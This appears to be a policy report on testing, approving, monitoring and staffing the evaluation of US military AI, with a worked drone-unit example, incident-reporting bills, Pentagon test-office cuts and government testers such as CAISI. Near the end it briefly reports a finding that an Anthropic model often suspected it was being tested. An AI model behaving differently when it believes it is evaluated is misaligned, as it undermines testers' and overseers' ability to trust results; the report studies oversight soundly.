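Passing control between the software and a person can be dangerous too. The department describes a team that examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network that had already gone through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. For each command in the system, the team asked what would happen if it was missing, wrongly given, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some instructions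 for handing over control were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely might itself have been unsafe. This method finds hazards but does not estimate their probability, and its results depend heavily on its users' expertise.

### Who approves use, and on what conditions

Some risk always remains after the trials, and someone with the authority to refuse it must decide whether to accept it. Under long-standing US system-safety practice, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, while serious and high risks go to progressively more senior officials. Autonomous weapons generally need additional senior reviews before development and before fielding. The testers should not decide whether to accept the risk, because they would then have a reason to defend that decision when new evidence appeared.

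The Department of Defense recommends recording the tolerable risk and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment, and communicating both to users and decision-makers. It also suggests certifying autonomous systems task by task, as armed forces do with people. An aircraft might be approved to follow a route before there is enough evidence to approve it to land on a ship. This allows earlier use of the parts that work, although judging complex tasks can be subjective.

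The drone unit's approval might contain these conditions:

- It covers one version of the software, one camera and one version of the display.
- The unit's stated operating conditions apply, and in haze crews must fly low enough for vehicles to be at least 45 pixels long.
- The approval expires after six months, and any shift leader may suspend it at once.

The people on shift have to know these conditions. Patriot was known to misclassify aircraft, but that knowledge did not reach the people operating it. The drone unit should show the main limits on the screen, have the software hide its flags outside those limits where possible, and rehearse the cases where it can't. It could give each analyst ten short clips, three of them outside the limits, and count how often the analyst stops using the flags.

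Accreditation could spare each unit from repeating the same basic tests. In June 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models used in its field, using a standardised evaluation. The announcement alone does not show that the pilot became permanent or that any model passed. The accreditor would have to state the limits of each accreditation, because a model that works on satellite images may fail on low-level drone video.

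### Monitoring after fielding

Testing before approval cannot find every failure, partly because many of the worst are very rare. The Department of Defense therefore recommends continued testing in realistic conditions, red-team attacks, and continuous monitoring through logs and user feedback. It acknowledges that this needs lasting resources, can disrupt operations and creates sensitive data that needs protection.

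A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct how a mistake happened. The drone unit should record the video, the software version, the flags and their scores, the flying height, the weather and the analyst's decision. For an autonomous vehicle, the department also suggests recording internal data, such as the system's picture of its surroundings. This data can help investigators distinguish a faulty sensor from poor training data or a programming error.

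A second analyst should then review a sample of the flags without seeing the first analyst's decision. The first analyst's decision is not a sufficient check, because analysts in the unit's trial accepted 70 per cent of the software's wrong answers.

Missed vehicles are harder to sample. On the unit's busy day, the software fails to flag 10 of the 100 military vehicles, leaving them among 9,811 unflagged objects. A random sample of 500 unflagged objects would contain, on average, only half a missed vehicle. The unit would do better to compare the software's flags with sightings from ground patrols or other sensors. It could also have analysts search whole clips from places where vehicles are likely.

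Monitoring can also detect drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in how well the system performs on them. On the busy day, about 52 per cent of the flags are wrong. Over seven such days the software would produce 1,323 flags and, if they were independent, the share that were wrong would rarely exceed 57 per cent by chance, so a higher figure should prompt an investigation. But if the number of military vehicles halved, about 69 per cent of flags would be wrong even with the same software. The unit should therefore check for a change in the enemy, the weather or the camera before it asks for a new model.

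### Retesting and rollback

The unit should decide in advance which changes require which tests.

| What changes | What the unit should retest |
|---|---|
| The model | Performance on new sealed images, resistance to attack, running on the ground station, and work with analysts |
| The camera or usual flying height | Detection by vehicle size, confidence figures and a set of live flights |
| The region or season | Detection and false flags on new flights in those conditions |
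| The display, instructions or training | Work with analysts |
| The error rate, or after a serious incident | The suspected cause, then all the functions that the fix could affect |

A new version can run in the background before anyone relies on it. Suppose the old and new versions process the same 1,000 vehicles, and the new one finds 40 that the old one misses, while the old one finds 20 that the new one misses. If the versions were equally good and the results for each vehicle were independent, those 60 disagreements would split at least this unevenly only about 1 per cent of the time. The new version is probably better overall, but the unit should also look at the 20 vehicles that only the old version found. If 15 of them are launchers, the update would make the software worse at finding launchers, which is one of its most important jobs.

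The unit also needs a way to return to the old version. It should keep the model, its settings and the matching display, and practise restoring all three during a shift. Keeping the old version may not be possible if a language model runs on a supplier's computers, because the supplier can withdraw it. The contract should therefore guarantee access to the old version for long enough to test its replacement. If an opponent has found a weakness in both versions, the only safe fallback may be to work without the software, so analysts still need to practise searching unaided.

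### Reporting incidents to other users

When an AI system fails in one unit, other units using the same software need to know what went wrong, because they may have the same fault. In May 2026, a House of Representatives subcommittee proposed a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. At the time, no federal programme comprehensively monitored such incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein.

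The draft text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defines an incident broadly. The definition covers AI that causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits or seriously degrades a mission, as well as near misses, where the AI could foreseeably have caused significant harm. If the drone unit's flags froze during a flight and an analyst noticed in time, the unit might still have to report the failure.

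A designated official would decide whether each report needed a response across the department, within one programme or locally. If the response was department-wide, the department would need a written correction plan and would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before operational use continued. This safeguard is weaker than it may appear, because retesting is only one of the responses the official could choose, and confirming that a fix is installed does not establish that it works.

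The programme would protect service members, civilian staff and contractors who report in good faith. Wiley Rein points out that this protection is limited because it forbids punishment only "on the basis of that report alone". The firm also thinks contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models if weaknesses in them could lead to broad reporting. Officials would send Congress annual totals from 2027 to 2031. A rise in those totals might mean either more failures or more willingness to report them.

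MeriTalk reported that the proposal was still in the bill when the House Armed Services Committee approved the bill in June. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed their own version (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The House committee released a final text on 8 December (Smith (2026), *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), but it was still a bill, so the programme was not yet law. Negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions from one chamber, so the May draft is evidence of what its sponsors wanted but not of what the Pentagon will have to do.

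A separate proposal, a bipartisan Senate bill, concerns commercial frontier models that the Pentagon already uses. It would require the defence secretary to create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### Thirty days to deploy a new model

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) welcomes the removal of many old barriers but argues that the Pentagon has not built up its capacity to evaluate what it adopts.

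Most of the Pentagon's detailed rules for testing AI are department policy, so the board could waive much of the AI testing manual, except where a statute also requires the same test. The board cannot waive the law that requires intelligence agencies to evaluate their AI.

President Trump reinforced the deadline on 5 June in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars and defined it to include AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum didn't name an office to do this work or direct money to it.

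The House committee's May draft would write into law a similar 30-day objective for models on the department's shared AI platforms. It would also require a register of each model's versions, performance and security status. Existing testing requirements would stay in force, so the objective would not permit anyone to skip a required test.

Thirty days is enough for some tests but not others. The 299 failure-free trials that the drone unit needed to rule out a 1 per cent freeze rate would take 15 days at 20 a day, half the time available. If a failure occurs on day 10 and the developer needs five days to fix it, a new run of 299 trials will finish on day 30, leaving no time for anything else.

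If the testers keep the faulty version, one failure extends the test to 24 days. Two failures extend it to 628 trials, or 32 days, which misses the deadline. Testing to a limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 150 days even without a failure.

Automation helps most when a trial needs neither an aircraft nor a person. A computer could run 299 document-summary tasks overnight.

| Check | What a computer can do | What people still have to do |
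|---|---|---|
| Known tasks | Run every task on each new version and compare the scores | Choose the tasks and check a sample of the scoring |
| Known attacks | Repeat them and record which succeed | Invent new attacks |
| Permissions | Try forbidden actions and check that the system blocks them | Decide what the system needs to access |
| Faults and emergencies | Simulate thousands of them and list the worst results | Confirm the important ones in live trials |
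| Performance in use | Watch for unusual inputs and rising error rates | Establish the correct answers and find the cause |
| Work with users | Record times and decisions | Take part in the trial and judge whether the result is acceptable |

Testers can prepare all of these before a release, and a developer could also help by supplying the model early. The 30-day target is reasonable for low-risk work if the tests already exist and anyone can stop the deployment when a model fails. It is much harder to defend for a use that needs live trials, particularly after cuts to the Pentagon's test staff.

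### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran campaign

The US used AI heavily in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The published figures come from different kinds of sources, all cited by Kane and Chaudhry.

| Statement | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
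|---|---|---|
| The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days | Pentagon data | How many strikes involved AI, and how |
| AI helped to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Reporting by the Washington Post | How many were already known, and how many recommendations people rejected |
| Maven has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a day | The book *Project Maven* | How thoroughly people checked them |
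| The Pentagon's capacity to evaluate AI has not kept pace with its use | Kane and Chaudhry's own judgement | Which tests this particular system passed |

The figures show that the campaign was large and fast, but they do not measure accuracy. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Spending ten minutes checking each target would take 167 hours in total, which seven officers working around the clock could complete in a day. Careful human review was therefore possible at that pace, but the target count does not show whether it happened.

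The figures also contain no information about how the system was tested. To judge the testing, an outsider would need to know which model version Central Command used, what its testers had approved it for, how often it proposed a wrong target in realistic trials, and how many wrong targets people caught. Maven's older image-recognition results cannot substitute for this information, because prioritising targets with a language model is a different task. The number of strikes is not evidence that the testing was adequate either, since a system can also produce wrong targets quickly.

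The Pentagon has also been slow to demonstrate results from its wider AI programme. It set a July 2026 deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority projects, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that it had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

### When delay costs more than testing saves

Supporters of faster deployment have a serious argument that delay also puts people at risk. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16s, according to Singletary and colleagues, and automatic systems can take over to prevent it. If such a system works, every extra month of testing leaves pilots without that protection. Troops without a working drone detector or a quick medical evacuation plan also face danger while they wait. The argument also applies to the X-62A's rapid updates, because slower testing would have left known faults in the software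 for longer.

The opposing argument is that a software fault can spread to every unit at once. A bad update could make hundreds of analysts miss the same launcher, whereas a poor human analyst affects one shift. The Patriot shootdowns also killed allied and American aircrew, who had not chosen that risk. Kane and Chaudhry add that hurried testing can slow adoption, because operators may bypass a system if nobody has established how it fails. That is plausible, although some users might instead trust the system too much.

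A simple calculation can show whether more testing is worth the delay. Suppose a new warning system would save two lives a month, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault that would lead to 40 deaths before anyone discovered it. Delaying the system for a month of testing would lead to two deaths. If the testing had an 80 per cent chance of catching the fault, it would prevent an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 40, or 3.2, deaths, so it would be worthwhile. A second month that raised the chance of catching the fault only to 90 per cent would not be, because it would lead to two more deaths and prevent an average of only 0.4.

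Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but officials can write down their estimates and see which ones would change the decision. They can also reduce what is lost by waiting. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends adapting test-safety rules for uncrewed systems, since a crash during a trial puts fewer people at risk when no crew is aboard. This would allow bolder trials earlier. Limited use can also provide some of the benefit sooner, if the missions are low-risk and the unit can quickly withdraw the system.

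The drone unit could reasonably start using its software over one valley after a few weeks of good results, because analysts still search the video themselves and can switch off the flags. The unit should require much more evidence before using the software to withhold video from analysts, because nobody would then be looking for the vehicles the software missed.

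## Staffing and equipping a test organisation

A drone unit with 20 analysts could not carry out all these tests alone. It would need help from a test organisation with specialist staff, protected data, suitable computers, somewhere to fly and the right to examine the supplier's software. That organisation would also need the authority to report a failure even when the people buying the software want it to pass.

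### The people it needs

Each kind of specialist on the drone unit's test should catch mistakes that the others might miss.

| Specialist | Main job | A mistake this person should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Calculates how many flights the test needs | Treating ten vehicles from one flight as ten separate pieces of evidence |
| Machine-learning engineer | Runs the software and examines its training data | Near-identical video frames in the training and test sets |
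| Human-factors specialist | Designs the trials with analysts | Leaving out the comparison with unaided analysts |
| Red-teamer | Attacks the software, the cameras and the procedures around them | Trusting a defence that has faced only old attacks |
| Operator | Checks that the test resembles real missions | Flying lower than crews would under fire |

In 2023 the National Academies found that the US Air Force had no service-wide group of AI experts. Nobody below the service's secretary and military chiefs had the authority to change AI testing across the service. The committee recommended putting a general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing, with enough money and authority to do the job. It also wanted the Air Force to find out which AI skills its people already had, track those people throughout their careers, move more of them into testing and consider placing some in operational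 units. A tester placed in the drone unit, for example, might notice within days that its analysts had stopped looking at the flags.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) found that the Pentagon had trouble hiring and keeping testers of every kind. The people who operate and maintain its main test ranges could not earn the professional credentials open to other testers. The board recommended creating a career path for them, using university courses, and giving testers temporary jobs in industry and programme offices. The Pentagon's training university was preparing courses on testing AI and autonomous systems, but limited funding slowed the work.

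The right mix of staff also depends on how often the software changes, and a test organisation that expects frequent updates needs more engineers who can automate tests. The board gives three examples. Software that recognises major combat vehicles changes slowly enough for testers to check each version themselves. Equipment that blocks roadside bombs may need an update within hours or days, so computers have to run most of the tests while a tester reviews the results. Electronic-warfare software that adapts during a fight changes too quickly for testers to review even automated test results, so they have to check its safety limits beforehand.

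### Data, computers and ranges

Keeping test images sealed takes ongoing work, because somebody has to record every use and replace the images when developers have learned too much from the scores. A programme that pays for test data only once will eventually test on stale images. The National Academies recommended that the Air Force treat data as a "first-class citizen" and invest in collecting and storing it and in building simulators that can add to it.

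Classified data cannot simply be moved to an unclassified computer, so an organisation that tests at three levels of classification needs working computers and test software at each level, and staff with the right clearances. Tools on the unclassified network may not be available on the others. In a survey by GAO, Congress's audit office, a Marine Corps respondent reported that tools for Responsible AI were unavailable in the classified environment (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI.

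A test range needs instruments, independent of the system under test, that record what happened. For the drone unit, these would include trackers on the vehicles and equipment to measure haze. An autonomous aircraft would also need closed airspace, realistic jamming and a dependable way to stop it. The Pentagon's operational test office found that no national range could fully test AI and autonomous systems.

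Money for improvements is scarce. The Defense Science Board counted about $6.5 billion of unfunded construction projects at the Pentagon's main test ranges and facilities. Construction funding had recently been slightly more than $100 million a year, so clearing the backlog at that pace would take about 65 years. Many of these projects are unrelated to AI, but AI testers have to compete with them for money.

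The board offers simulation as its main alternative and praises the Joint Simulation Environment, a government-owned facility where pilots fly simulated F-35s that run software from the real aircraft. Testers check the simulator by comparing real flights with the same missions flown in it, and the Air Force's operational test agency has accredited it for the F-35's operational testing. The simulator can stage battles with far more aircraft and threats than an outdoor range can. Even so, the board concludes that digital tools will not replace live testing.

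### Rights to the data and the model

Testers can examine a supplier's model only as far as the contract allows. An Air Force respondent told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The drone unit should ask for the right to:

- run every version on government computers without the developer present
- learn where the training images came from and search them for copies of the test images
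- give a red team full access to the model
- share test results with other government users.

The unit should negotiate these terms while suppliers are still competing for the contract. A supplier may object that its model and training data are its most valuable property. As a compromise, testers could inspect them on a protected computer without taking copies, although this may limit the attacks a red team can try.

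Offices could reuse contract terms on data rights and testing that worked elsewhere, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not systematically collecting such lessons. GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them at the Pentagon. Officials at all four agencies said their policies did not require them to record what they had learned. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation to change its policy.

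### Authority to report bad results

Test findings are of little use if testers cannot get them to decision-makers. US law requires the operational test office to give Congress an annual report, including an unclassified version that can be shared without restriction. According to the watchdog group POGO, another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because AI can combine many details that seem harmless separately, but it is a better reason to leave sensitive details out of future reports than to remove old ones that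 anyone could already have copied. POGO found that people who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the same website on 17 August, so removing the links hindered the public more than it would have hindered a determined adversary.

Rank also affects a tester's authority. The office's deputy directors used to be senior executives, roughly equivalent to two-star generals, so they could deal with the leaders of weapons programmes as near equals. The Pentagon eliminated those positions in 2025. More junior officials took on the deputy roles alongside their existing work, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's director told GAO that he was trying to turn the roles into senior supervisory posts.

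### The 2025 cuts

These changes were part of a larger reduction. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. His memo also allowed for 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. Contractor support was to end within seven days.

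Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not support agility or efficient use of resources. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. In November 2025 he described the Pentagon's broader approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would take more chances in buying weapons to get them to troops sooner.

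The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the authorised civilian posts by area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
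| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to 89 instead of 126, perhaps because they omit units that later closed. Defense News reports that the office closed two directorates, including the one that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Closing that one may matter more for AI than the total number of posts lost.

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, some had merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The workload per person still grew, from about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts to nearly six when posts were fewest, then fell to nearly four by January 2026.

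The officials who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. Some also lost access to test data for about two months because the Institute for Defense Analyses managed the data and its support contract had stopped. Cuts to secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

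The office also covers few of the Pentagon's fast-track programmes, which bypass some of the usual steps in buying weapons. Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them, but in February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. Officials feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. An AI project on that track could therefore receive no scrutiny from the office.

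The Pentagon's case for the cuts has some merit. The office oversees tests that the armed services carry out, so a smaller office need not mean fewer tests, and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. GAO's warning about faults comes largely from staff whose offices had shrunk, and GAO identified no fielded weapon that had failed as a result. But the loss of data and secure workspace is a fact, not a staff opinion. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation, according to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published.

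A year before the 2025 order, the Defense Science Board compared the existing structure of test oversight with two ways of merging developmental and operational oversight. It concluded that neither merger was likely to make testing faster or more efficient. The order kept the operational test office separate but left it much smaller, which was not one of the options the board compared.

### Gaps in Responsible AI

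Staff shortages also affect the Pentagon AI office. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the office's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026, the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring.

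Before that restructuring, in August 2025, the AI office had stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and become part of the research and engineering organisation. Supporters argued that this would help turn laboratory work into military tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* quotes a critic who thought the move signalled to the force that AI was not a priority.

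The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the Pentagon are meant to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they faced during the gap. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what other organisations were doing when it set up its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter, so GAO considers it at risk of lapsing again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI plan remained unfinished.

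GAO also surveyed ten Pentagon organisations about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results.

| Subject | Organisations that had it or expected it | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance setting up an oversight body, or steps towards it | 9 | 1 had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 | 3 did not know |
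| Identification of operational risks | 6 | 4 had not |

Four respondents also reported that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI principles. Those systems may still have been tested, since a requirement to find 90 per cent of vehicles is a useful test of reliability even if nobody has linked it to a principle. The four organisations that had not identified operational risks are more worrying, because testers need to know what could go wrong before they choose their tests.

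Ten uses cannot represent the whole department, and the survey ended in August 2025. Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs, but GAO still lists both as open.

### Progress on guidance and staffing

The written guidance has improved since the National Academies' study. In 2023, the operational test office had published no formal guidance on testing AI across the department. By early 2025, the Pentagon had issued its testing manual, its guidebook and four test frameworks, but the number of people available to oversee this work then fell.

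Congress has tried to fill some of the gaps through the defence act for fiscal 2026. Section 1533, *Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight* (2025), requires a cross-department team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, test procedures and security, and how the Pentagon can use assessments by other government agencies. Section 1534, *Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence* (2025), requires a task force to coordinate isolated computing environments where staff can build and evaluate AI without affecting live systems. The head of the Pentagon AI office leads both groups.

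| Deadline | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the task force on isolated computing environments |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team |
| 1 August 2026 | Brief Congress on the task force's goals |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

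The first three deadlines have passed, but outsiders may not learn whether the Pentagon met them, because Congress required private briefings on these steps instead of public reports.

The definition of a major AI system leaves out many small ones. It covers deployed systems that have at least 500 Pentagon users a year and affect an information system that is important or whose compromise would cause serious harm. The drone unit's software, used by 20 analysts, would not count unless enough other units adopted it and it met the other conditions. Neither section creates permanent test posts or funds them.

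Section 904 of the same act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the operational test office to perform its legal duties. The two members of Congress argue that GAO's findings show the Pentagon is not doing this. The office also missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The report was due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had not submitted it by May. In June it was still analysing its workforce and workload.

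The fiscal 2027 defence bill, which was not yet law when its final text appeared on 8 December, could add to the work. If the House committee's proposals for incident reports and a register of models are enacted, someone will have to investigate the incidents and keep the register accurate.

### How many testers would be enough?

Suppose 38 of the 378 reported AI uses, or about one in ten, are important enough to need two full tests a year. If each test takes a team of four three weeks, testing would require 38 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 912 person-weeks a year. If each tester works 46 weeks a year after holidays and training, the Pentagon would need about 20 full-time testers, or five teams.

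This estimate is low because it leaves out managers, data labelling, building test tools and time lost to bad weather. A team of four also cannot include all five kinds of specialist, so the teams would have to share specialists or hire more. Testing each of the 38 uses every month would require about 119 testers, and testing all 378 uses twice a year would require about 197.

Yearly totals can also hide a sudden rush of testing. Suppose 20 of the 38 uses depend on the same language model and its developer releases a new version. Five teams would need 12 weeks to retest all 20, longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models. If automation cut each test to one week, the same teams could finish in 28 days. An organisation in this position might gain more from engineers who automate tests than from another team that runs them by hand.

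Twenty testers would be few for a department of this size, but nearly seven times as many people as the Responsible AI Division had in February 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the armed services have their own testers, and nobody has published how many of them can test AI. The Pentagon planned to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but a year before that date it had given GAO no update. Until those jobs are labelled, it cannot easily tell how many of the 20 testers it already employs.

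## Choosing who tests: in-house teams, government institutes and independent centres

A government that is short of AI testers can use third-party testing, in which the tester neither built the system nor will use it. Its main attraction is independence, but a tester that is independent of the developer can still depend heavily on the buyer.

### Independent of whom?

Four groups might want to influence a test of the drone unit's software. The developer wants to sell it. The programme manager buying it may have promised delivery by June, and has little to gain from a bad result in May. Among the users, overworked analysts may want the software whatever its score, while others may fear that it will replace them. Senior officials may want good results before a budget vote, or may prefer to have no results reported before then.

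The Pentagon's operational test office is independent of the armed services that buy and use weapons, but not of the defence secretary, who cut its staff in 2025. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI models, neither builds nor buys weapons, but SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that it has no permanent legal standing. CAISI's appointed director, Collin Burns, was forced out after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. A tester's ties to a company it evaluates are a fair concern. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, and an institute whose leader can be removed that quickly is poorly protected from political pressure.

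Independence from users has a cost, because users know the mission best and an outsider may choose unrealistic tests.

### How the candidates compare

| Tester | Access and secrecy | Skill and speed | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the whole model, but may lack clearance for secret data about threats | Knows its own product and can test daily | Usually part of the price | Profits from a pass |
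| Military test agency | Has troops, ranges and secret data; sees the model only as far as the contract allows | Strong on operations, often short of AI specialists; may wait for a range | Public budget | May belong to the service that wants the system |
| Civilian government institute | Sees models that developers agree to share; needs secure facilities for secret work | Strong on general models, weaker on military tasks | Public budget | Exposed to political pressure |
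| Research centre funded by government | Special access to government data, with cleared staff | Often combines technical and military knowledge; needs a formal task first | Government pays for each project | Depends on its sponsor |
| Commercial laboratory | Sees what its client provides | Quick at routine tests | Fee for each test | Wants repeat business |

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not conduct evaluations tied to national security on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies don't have the government's secret knowledge of what opponents can do.

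Governments have access to classified information but struggle to hire AI specialists. U.S. federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even average specialists, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Agencies also often lack the computing power to test large models, as Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji points out in *U.S. Secures Early Access to Frontier AI Models Amid Cybersecurity Alarms*, which describes agreements with developers as a way to fill the gap. These agreements make agencies more capable of testing but also more dependent on the companies whose models they test.

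### What the Commission recommended

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which brought "justified confidence" into defence policy, also proposed independent test centres. In its final report, the Commission recommended them only for national-security AI that "could impact U.S. persons", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition* (2021). In American law, "U.S. persons" are mainly citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are.

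The recommendation belongs to the report's material on privacy and civil liberties, which NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* summarises. That chapter covers intelligence collection, border screening and domestic security. The Commission's separate chapter on justified confidence addresses its main testing recommendations to the Department of Defense and NIST, and its summary does not mention third-party centres.

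Under the plan in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), from two months earlier, a national laboratory, a university-affiliated research centre or a federally funded research and development centre could have run the centres' tests. Both kinds of research centre are non-profits that the government funds to meet long-term needs its own staff and other companies could not meet as well, according to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers* (2021).

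Testing would have been mandatory for "high-stakes" systems and voluntary for the rest. The draft left it to an unnamed organisation to define "high-stakes" by setting thresholds based on the risk to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. The Commission also wanted the centres to give agencies expertise they lacked in-house.

Software that helps decide who goes on a no-fly list would clearly fall within the proposal. The drone unit's software, used over a foreign battlefield, probably would not, even if its errors could kill people. Advocates of independent centres for weapons or battlefield intelligence can use the Commission's reasoning about expertise, but cannot fairly claim that the Commission recommended such centres.

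No centre with this mandate appears to exist. The law that took effect in December 2025 makes the head of each intelligence agency responsible for evaluating that agency's AI, which leaves the choice of an outside tester to the agency. The government has instead expanded testing of commercial frontier models, for a different purpose.

### What the existing bodies test

CAISI agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, including in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, which the Trump administration has since renegotiated (Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Officials from several departments can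 take part through a joint task force.

These tests concentrate on whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make biological or chemical weapons. A brigade choosing an assistant needs to know things like how often the model invents a source. A model that couldn't help anyone make a weapon could still write unreliable summaries.

CAISI has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the national cyber director, citing national security, told the centre to stop releasing public reports on advanced models. Some related work is still made public, such as DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, which the company Scale published in October through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale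 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses what appears to be a new acronym).

NIST, which houses CAISI, separately runs the evaluation platform it launched in July. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them all on the same unseen data, so buyers can compare suppliers (NIST, 2026). But the first three tasks, listed in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None is military, so the drone unit could copy the method but not use the scores.

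Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, also tests general models before and after release. It publishes some of its findings, including that an Anthropic model often suspected it was being tested. Microsoft is working with the institute to evaluate high-risk capabilities, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*. The Ministry of Defence remains responsible for showing that a system suits a military task.

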